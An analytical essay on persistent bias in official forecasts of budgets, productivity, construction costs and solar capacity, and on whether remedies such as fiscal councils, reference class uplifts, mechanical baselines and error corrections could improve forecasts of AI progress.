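Official forecasts of budgets, construction costs and energy supply all missed in the same direction for decades. Officials in these fields have far fewer results to learn from than weather forecasters, who get thousands a year. Governments also use the officials' figures to justify decisions, while rain doesn't depend on what forecasters predict.

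### Budgets that were supposed to balance

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with actual outcomes. On average, governments overestimated economic growth and their budget balances, and the errors were larger for forecasts made further ahead.

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance forecast too high by |
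|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| 2 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| 3 | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

The US and UK forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so their governments kept predicting that the deficits would disappear.

Overoptimistic growth forecasts explain a good part of the budget error. Frankel found that when growth was one percentage point lower than forecast, the budget balance was about half a point lower. For forecasts made three years ahead, the 1.8-point growth error would therefore account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error. Politicians may also have spent more than planned.

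Many of the European series run only from 2001 to 2009, so the 2008–09 recession strongly affects the averages. Larch, Malzubris and Busse, in *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*, looked at European Union countries from 1998 to 2019 and found a smaller error, with growth about one percentage point lower than governments had forecast three years earlier. Removing the most extreme years reduced the bias further, but it remained substantial in several countries.

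Governments' budget forecasts were more optimistic in booms. Frankel estimated that three-year forecasts were too high by 1.4% of GDP when the economy was at its long-run trend, and by another 0.29% of GDP for each percentage point the economy was above trend. However, the state of the economy explained less than a tenth of the variation in the errors. Forecasts were also too optimistic in slumps, when officials expected a quicker recovery than they got.

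### Rules that made forecasts worse

Legal limits are a common remedy for deficits. Countries that use the euro agreed to keep deficits below 3% of GDP, but a government can meet such a limit on paper by forecasting more growth instead of cutting spending. Frankel found that two-year-ahead budget forecasts from countries bound by the limit were more optimistic than those from other countries by 0.9% of GDP. The differences at one and three years were not statistically significant.

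The limit seems to have mattered most in booms. In the countries bound by it, each percentage point above trend added about 0.54 to the three-year error, compared with 0.29 across all countries. The regression Frankel used to get the higher figure assumes that booms had no effect on the other countries' forecasts, so it doesn't directly test whether the two groups differed.

Frankel found no sign that countries' budget forecasts were too optimistic in the five years before they joined the euro. These countries had to show good results to be admitted, so an optimistic forecast would have gained them little.

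### Chile's expert panels

Chile depends heavily on copper exports, so its government will spend too much if it mistakes a temporary rise in the copper price for a permanent one. Since 2000, Chile has set a target for its structural balance, the budget balance it would have if output and the copper price were at their long-run levels. When they are above those levels, the government has to save the extra revenue.

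Chile has two panels of outside experts that meet in the middle of each year. One estimates how far output is from its trend, and the other estimates the medium-term copper price. Chile uses outside experts because a finance minister who chose these figures could avoid saving by declaring that a high copper price was normal. Elected politicians still decide on taxes and spending.

During the copper boom of 2003–08, Chile saved most of the extra revenue, although this made the government very unpopular. When prices collapsed in 2009, the government could afford to spend heavily, and its popularity recovered. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel credits the panels rather than the target alone.

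The forecast errors are weaker evidence that the panels helped than they first appear. Chile's one-year forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for only about a third of that time, so the averages can't show whether Chile's forecasts were less cautious before 2000. The average budget error was also several times larger than the 0.2% across all 33 countries, although it was in the safer direction. Chile's record shows that official forecasts can avoid being too optimistic, but it doesn't show that Chile's forecasters were unbiased.

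### Independent fiscal councils

Many countries have since set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that make or check official forecasts. Larch and colleagues report that every EU country except Poland had one, and cite research finding that budget forecasts were less biased and more accurate where councils existed. In the raw averages, forecasts of the budget balance before interest payments were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP in countries with a council. For growth, the difference was only about 0.1 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between countries and years, the researchers found no clear effect on growth forecasts and only weak evidence that councils reduced bias in budget forecasts.

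Growth forecasts may have had less room to improve, because banks and international organizations publish their own, which makes an implausible official figure easy to spot. Few outsiders can forecast a government's budget in the same detail.

Councils also concentrate on the coming year, when bias is smallest. Larch and colleagues describe cases in which a council or the European Commission approved the forecast for the next year but found the forecasts for later years too optimistic. The criticism of the later years was published, but usually only the verdict on the next year had consequences.

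### The Office for Budget Responsibility

The United Kingdom went further in 2010 by giving responsibility for its official forecasts to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). By law, the OBR must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. There are 15 years of results from this arrangement.

The July 2025 review, as quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that since 2010 the OBR had underestimated economic growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average. It had overestimated growth by 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.7 points five years ahead. Outside forecasters made almost the same errors, underestimating growth by 0.5 points one year ahead and overestimating it by 0.6 points five years ahead.

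If political pressure had caused the OBR's optimism, we would expect private forecasters to have been noticeably less optimistic. Their record was similar, which suggests that both groups misjudged the economy for the same reasons. Freeing a forecast from government influence can't correct a mistake that nearly all economists make.

The mistake was mainly about productivity, or output per hour worked, which grew by about 2.1% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and by about 0.6% a year in the 2010s. The OBR assumed growth would recover to about 1.25% a year, roughly halfway between the two rates (Thwaites and Christensen, *Trend setters*, 2025), but productivity growth kept falling short of that. Chadha (2023) attributes the errors largely to expecting a return to the average rate without enough analysis of why productivity had slowed.

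AI forecasters who expected progress to return to its pre-2024 pace made a similar assumption. That pace was slower, so their forecasts were too low, whereas the OBR's were too high.

The OBR corrected its productivity forecast slowly, with a large cut in November 2017, a small one in March 2020 and another large one in November 2025. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), the 2025 cut lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. The new figure was still at the top of the range of outside forecasts and well above actual growth of 0.4% a year from 2020 to 2024.

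The error reviews probably helped prompt these corrections. Schomberg, reporting for Reuters on the July 2025 review, quotes an economist who recalled that an earlier review had foreshadowed the 2017 cut. The 2025 cut also came four months after a review that highlighted the five-year error. But eight years passed between the two large cuts, even though the OBR published a review every year.

The delay was understandable because productivity figures are erratic and statisticians often revise them. For the year to mid-2025, official data showed productivity falling by 0.5%, but Thwaites and Christensen estimated from tax records that it had risen by 1.6%. A forecaster who changed the long-run assumption after every such figure would mostly be following noise. Thwaites and Christensen propose that the OBR reconsider the assumption every year and publish its conclusions before starting the detailed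 forecast. They also criticize the OBR for not explaining what would change its mind.

Thwaites and Christensen calculate that lowering assumed productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points would cost the government £14 billion in 2029–30, about as much as it would gain by adding two pence in the pound to the basic rate of income tax.

### Forecasts that assume policy won't change

British governments have also usually borrowed more than official forecasts predicted. *Chancellors’ responses to economic news*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, compares borrowing in each year since 1982–83 with the median of the official forecasts for that year. Borrowing was higher than the median three quarters of the time. If we treat this as 30 years out of 40, the same number of coin tosses would give at least 30 heads only about 0.1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because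 one recession can raise borrowing for several years in a row.

The Treasury made these forecasts until 2010, and the OBR has made them since. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), the OBR acknowledges that it, too, has tended to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing.

In March 2024, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the financial year 2024–25. The government borrowed £152 billion, 75% more than forecast, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026). The OBR's most recent review, *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), attributes this especially large error mainly to persistent inflation, higher interest rates and a new government's decision to spend much more on public services.

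The OBR bases its central forecast on the government's stated policy, even though it describes later changes in policy as "the rule rather than the exception". If governments usually announce spending restraint for future years and then relax it, a spending forecast based on those announcements will be too low. American politicians have exploited a similar convention. Frankel describes how Congress passed tax cuts with an expiry date it didn't intend to keep, so the independent Congressional Budget Office had to project only a limited loss of revenue.

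The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes figures that let readers allow for its errors. In November 2025 it expected the government to meet its main budget target with £22 billion to spare. It also reported that its four-year borrowing forecasts had typically been off by £54 billion, and put the chance of meeting the target at only 59%.

### Reference class forecasting

Planners of large construction projects have a longer record of erring in one direction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and the estimates had not improved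 in 70 years.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that honest mistakes couldn't explain such a lasting bias, and that promoters deliberately underestimated costs to get projects approved. Other researchers, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, dispute this. They argue that planners often change a project after the decision to build, so some of the extra money pays for something different from what was first estimated.

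Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate without settling that dispute. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar completed projects, such as urban railways.
2. List by what percentage each one exceeded its estimate, from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what risk of going over budget is acceptable, and add the percentage that would have been enough for the remaining share of the projects.

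In 2004 the UK's Department for Transport published percentages, called uplifts, that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated in this way.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk | Uplift for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | 83% |

One of the first uses of these uplifts was for a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for unforeseen expenses, giving about £319 million. The rail uplift for a 50% risk of overrun raises the basic cost to £357 million (255 × 1.40), and the uplift for a 20% risk raises it to £400 million (255 × 1.57). The planners' 25% allowance would therefore have been too small for more than half of the comparable projects.

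Edinburgh's project went over budget despite the correction. The city eventually built a single shortened line, which opened in 2014 at a reported cost of £776 million, against approved funding of £545 million. One overrun can't show that the method fails, since some projects can be expected to exceed even a well-chosen budget.

The UK Treasury has required similar adjustments across government since 2003. Its guidance drew on a review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, and suggested starting with an uplift of up to 24% for standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering and 66% for unusual civil engineering. Planners may then reduce the uplift if they show they have dealt with particular risks. This rewards good preparation, but optimistic planners can also use it to justify removing the correction.

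### Whether uplifts reduce overruns or hide them

An uplift raises the budget, so it almost automatically reduces the recorded overrun. Suppose a railway estimated at £100 million ends up costing £145 million, an overrun of 45%. With a 40% uplift, the budget would have been £140 million and the overrun less than 4%. The uplift would have made the forecast much more accurate without changing what the railway cost.

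Critics worry that the project would cost more, because contractors and managers who know about the extra money have less reason to save it. If the final cost rose to £155 million, the recorded overrun would still be only 11%. Comparing overruns before and after the change would show a large improvement, even though the public had paid £10 million more. To detect padding, researchers have to compare final costs as well as overruns, for example the cost per kilometer of similar track.

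The funder can limit padding by holding the uplift in a separate reserve that project managers can't spend without permission. Padding isn't a problem when correcting rain forecasts.

### Solar power

The solar power projections in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* were too low for well over a decade. The 2010 edition projected that the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. Metayer, Breyer and Fell calculated in 2015 that the world had reached that level by January of that year. By the end of 2024, it had more than 2,000 gigawatts.

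The IEA repeatedly raised the level of its solar projections but for years did not correct the trend, and it continued to expect annual capacity additions to stay roughly constant. They rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 100 in 2018 and more than 400 in 2023.

Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reported that the 2020 edition's main scenario had 43% more solar output in 2040 than the 2018 edition's. One reason was a new analysis of borrowing costs, which showed that solar power was 20–50% cheaper than the IEA had thought.

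The IEA says in its defense that its scenarios aren't forecasts. The main scenario describes what would happen under policies that governments have adopted or announced, and the IEA can't be expected to foresee new subsidies. This reasonably explains part of the error, but not the mistaken cost estimates. And if governments keep adding support for solar power, readers who use the scenario as a forecast will be misled in the same direction each time. The OBR's borrowing forecasts have the same weakness.

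The US Energy Information Administration also bases its main projection on existing law. Since the 1990s it has regularly published reviews showing how often its past projections of each quantity were too high and how large the errors were. In 2016 it examined its record on wind and solar power and acknowledged that it had underestimated both. This was partly because Congress repeatedly extended tax credits that the projections had assumed would expire. Although the agency had measured the error and knew one of its causes, its main projection still had to follow existing law.

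### What each remedy changes

Giving a forecast to an independent body helps most when the people who would otherwise make it gain from a particular answer. It did little to correct British productivity forecasts because private economists, who had no budget to defend, were just as optimistic. An error review shows forecasters and their readers past errors, but someone still has to decide that an error will continue and change the next forecast, which took the OBR eight years.

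A numerical correction can be applied to a forecast without first persuading the forecaster. Subtracting the OBR's average five-year error of 0.7 percentage points from its November 2025 forecast of 1.5% growth in 2030 would have left 0.8%, but that correction would have been too crude. The average includes errors from before the OBR lowered its productivity assumption, so subtracting all of it would correct some of the same mistake twice. It also includes errors caused by the pandemic that no adjustment to the productivity assumption could have prevented.

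Corrections based on past errors can make forecasts worse if the bias changes direction. Frankel cites research showing that the White House budget office overestimated tax revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. A correction calculated from the first period would have lowered the forecasts in the second, when they were already too low.

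## Which remedies can carry over to AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress have several faults, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. Paying people for accuracy, for example, doesn't help someone who starts from an outdated score.

| Fault | Remedy | Trials on AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing feedback | Score many questions with short deadlines, and repeat them | LEAP, AI Digest's yearly surveys, forecasters' own reviews |
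| Too low an assumed rate of progress | Publish simple projections beside the human forecast | The XPT compared participants with two simple rules |
| A steady bias | Add the average past error to the next forecast | The AI Futures Project rescaled its scenario |
| Pressure to please an audience | Reward accuracy | Hypermind, the XPT and LEAP |
| Unclear or leading questions | Give random groups different wordings | AI Impacts' surveys |
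| Outdated information | Disclose AI companies' internal results | METR's study of Anthropic |

Several surveys have randomly varied their wording, but no one seems to have run a randomized test of the other remedies on AI forecasts. For those remedies, we can see whether forecasts improved afterward, but not whether the remedy caused the improvement.

### Repeated and public surveys

LEAP is the closest equivalent to the intelligence tournament. It ran eight surveys of its panel between June 2025 and May 2026 and scores the answers as questions resolve. It also collects the panelists' written reasons, so researchers can later check which arguments accompanied the worst forecasts. Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of these reasons.

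Panelists' forecasts of AI progress looked too low in the eighth survey as well as the first, so there is no sign yet that taking part has corrected the error. The Forecasting Research Institute could test whether feedback improves accuracy by sending a random half of the panel a table of their past errors before the next survey. If that half then made more accurate forecasts than the rest, the feedback would be the likely reason.

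Some of LEAP's questions will give no useful feedback for decades. In spring 2026 it asked whether more than half of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. titotal's objection to questions settled by a panel also applies here, since each answer depends on beliefs about the panelists as well as about AI.

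AI Digest's survey gives faster feedback. Respondents make forecasts for the end of the same year, and the organizers publish each result with their reasons for it. They have opened a survey for 2026. But because the respondents are volunteers, a smaller error in 2026 could just mean that different people took part. The fairest comparison would use only people who answered both surveys.

A public scorecard is less useful if it doesn't record probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 53% as correct, or 66% with partial credit. That would be good calibration if its writers had been 50% confident in each prediction, but terrible if they had been 90% confident. The hit rate also doesn't show whether the missed predictions expected too much progress or too little. Some of the predictions aren't about technical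 progress, such as the correct one that the chipmaker Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Todd's review of October 2026 is more informative because the forecasts had ranges. Three results fell within the ranges, and two fell outside because progress was much faster than expected. Todd also identified the mistakes behind the errors, and forecast more accurately after correcting them.

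Self-review can also reveal the opposite error. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but less than those arguments suggested.

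People who publish such reviews probably care more than most about accuracy, and they choose which of their statements count as forecasts. Todd acknowledges that the numbers in the March 2025 article weren't formal forecasts. A review is more convincing when the forecaster listed the questions and probabilities beforehand.

### Tournaments on nearer milestones

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, as part of a wider program that includes independent checks of influential forecasting models. Deadlines of six months to two years would suit AI well, because results would arrive soon enough to affect the next forecast and fewer benchmarks would saturate before the deadline.

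Spreading questions over several rounds does more to reveal bias than adding questions. If errors on questions in the same round have a correlation of 0.3, then 80 questions in one round provide about as much evidence of bias as 3.2 independent questions. Splitting the 80 into four successive half-year rounds raises that to about 12, provided that the surprises in different rounds are unrelated.

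Tournaments alone don't remove bias. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analyzed still underestimated benchmark scores. Writing the questions is also expensive. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) explains that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which many important ideas about AI lack. One solution is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as a Georgetown University research center did. Writing more questions raises the cost further, and forecasters can find answering similar questions dull.

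Organizers also need tests that will still work at the deadline. Sarma and colleagues suggest benchmarks with new questions every month and private test sets that AI companies don't control. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Mechanical baselines

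A mechanical baseline is a forecast that anyone can calculate from a rule fixed in advance. The simplest rule is that nothing will change, and a second is that the recent trend will continue. If organizers published both baselines beside every human forecast and scored all three, readers could see what human judgment added. The National Hurricane Center similarly compares its forecasts with a simple model.

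We can calculate the no-change baseline for four of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, using the scores after the o3 announcement. Its average error was 30.3 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the respondents' medians. Anyone who expected a substantial rise would have beaten this baseline, so the trend rule is a harder test.

The baseline is also harder to define, because many new benchmarks have no past scores to extend. An organizer could borrow the rate from similar benchmarks. The four benchmarks in the survey gained an average of 2.2 logits during 2025, counting from the scores first listed. At that rate, a score of 20% on a new benchmark would rise to 69% in a year. But the individual gains ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 logits, which would put the new score anywhere from 45% to 89%, so the baseline needs a range as well as a median.

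The choice of trend can be contentious too, so it makes sense to publish both an older and a newer one. In LEAP's spring survey, the baselines for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would have been 1.5 hours for no change, about 3.4 hours for the older trend and about 8 hours for the newer, faster one. These baselines would have made it clear that the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours matched the older trend. Panelists might have had good reasons to expect that trend, but they would have had to explain them.

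The AI Futures Project has published simple projections alongside its more complicated model. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI ones. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate of the current speedup, gave February 2027. These forecasts span more than a year, which is a reason not to rely on one model. But the team chose the methods after reading METR's report, so they are not a strict baseline.

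### Adding the average past error

A numerical correction is the most direct remedy for a steady bias. Suppose someone had corrected the AI Digest medians at the start of 2025 using Hypermind's errors from June 2022. On the logit scale, the 2022 results were above Hypermind's forecasts by 1.94 for MATH, 0.44 for MMLU and 0.12 for video recognition, and below by 0.18 for altered pictures. On average, they were 0.58 above.

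Adding 0.6 to a logit multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or 1.82. The median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, or odds of 1.5, so the correction raises it to odds of 2.73, or 73%. The table applies the same correction to all four benchmarks with percentage scores. A plus sign means progress was faster than forecast.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Result | Error before | Error after |
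|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 72.6% | +12.6 | −0.6 |
| Cybench | 62% | 75% | 82% | +20 | +7.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −12.1 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 55% | 40.7% | +0.7 | −14.1 |

The correction makes the forecasts more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. It reduces the average size of the error slightly, from 10.1 to 8.5 points, but forecasts that were too low by 6.6 points on average become too high by 4.9. The correction was too large because the bias was smaller in 2025 than in 2022. Adding 0.3, half the correction, would have left an average bias of 0.6 points, but no one could have known in advance that this was the right amount.

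The 0.6 was fragile because most of it came from the MATH benchmark. If Google had announced Minerva one day later, the average error in 2022 would have been about −0.1 logits, and the same method would have slightly lowered the 2025 forecasts.

The AI Futures Project had a similar experience with a real forecast, its scenario AI 2027, in which AI advances from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, after finding that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, the team calculated that at that pace the same advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, it also expected slower growth in computing power and staff to add some delay. The 65% figure was a fair summary of 2025, but the pace then changed, and by November 2026 the team expected AI to be able to replace a company's researchers during 2027.

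Corrections would be safer if organizers adjusted for only part of the past error, recalculated the adjustment after each round, and published the original forecast alongside the corrected one. They also have to decide when an error warrants a correction. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI thinks that as a group they shouldn't change their views much, since the result may have been chance.

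### AI systems as forecasters

Organizers may soon be able to get most of their forecasts from AI. Forecasting systems built on language models search for relevant news, break a question into parts and combine several estimates into a probability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for that difference.

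Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system.

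These results are stronger evidence than those from studies that test AI on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against trusting such studies because information about the outcome can leak into the AI's sources.

Neither comparison measures how well AI forecasts AI progress. ForecastBench generates half its questions from data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The other half come from prediction platforms, and the institute's comparison doesn't separate out the questions about AI. Examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* include the price of gasoline and the global temperature in March. Superforecasters already did well on these kinds of questions.

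The little evidence on AI questions is discouraging. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. One event that was given a 5% chance proves little, and Alexander notes that some experts doubt AI questions pose a special problem, but the AI forecasters did make the same error as the human ones.

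### Whether AI forecasters copy people

AI systems could repeat human errors by copying human forecasts. On ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting that number unchanged.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
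|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| Institute's own test models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
| Institute's own test models, with it | 68.1 |
| Copying the market's probability | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market's probability, the institute's test models did barely better than always answering 50%. Of 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after an adjustment for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters beat the market without that adjustment, which Dominus argues is a fair way to judge them because others had singled them out before the analysis. So the best system probably improves the market's forecast, while most make it worse.

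Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed out that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's probabilities. An independent forecaster about as good as the market would also agree with it often, so the correlation doesn't prove copying. The superforecasters saw the market's probabilities too, and some mentioned using them. Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, though it can't hide every opinion published elsewhere.

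Relying on a good consensus is sensible for most subjects, but for AI progress it could pass on the consensus's bias. A simple experiment could test this by giving a system the same AI questions twice, once with the human median and once without, and comparing both sets of answers with the actual outcomes and with an extrapolated trend. Such tests are inexpensive to run, and a system could answer hundreds of questions every month, which would show any bias much sooner than a yearly survey of people.

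### Results inside AI companies

Better methods can't make up for missing information. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

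The study quickly changed forecasts and was the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. Davidson (2026) also concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than expected. Forecasters could not have learned this from benchmark scores alone, because METR's guess at how much of the acceleration AI caused depended on evidence about how Anthropic's staff worked.

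Outsiders can check only part of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Forecasters who revised their dates by a year or more were relying heavily on METR's judgment.

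Outside review can also correct a company's own account. Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

Regularly publishing a few scores would cost companies less than an 11-week study and could have prevented some errors, such as the outdated starting figure in LEAP's spring survey. The companies would have to commit in advance to which scores they would publish and when. Otherwise they could release only their best results, and forecasts might then overestimate the speed of progress. Sarma and colleagues think companies may be reluctant to share such figures unless their competitors do the same, and suggest an industry agreement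 or help from governments.

### Politics and economics

Learning to forecast benchmarks may not make someone better at forecasting AI's effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the forecasters with the best records succeeded mainly by taking steady trends in capability seriously. Governments, economies and public opinion will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and capability trends don't show how a president will react or whether China and the United States will negotiate.

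Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning, followed by AI agents. But it predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and neither happened to the extent predicted. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete.

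Two scenarios with the same lead author are weak evidence for a general rule, but the AI Digest respondents also forecast benchmarks much better than they forecast AI revenue or public concern. Superforecasters earned their reputations on political questions, so it might help to have AI specialists forecast what the systems will be able to do and superforecasters forecast how governments and voters would respond in each case. This would also make assumptions about policy explicit. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, for instance, assumes that no one deliberately slows AI development by much.

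AI systems could in principle answer many such "if this, then that" questions, which people find tedious. But Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier.

Corrections learned from benchmark forecasts are even less likely to transfer than forecasting skill. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Adding 0.6 on the logit scale, as in the benchmark example, would have raised their forecast to 3.6%, further from the result.
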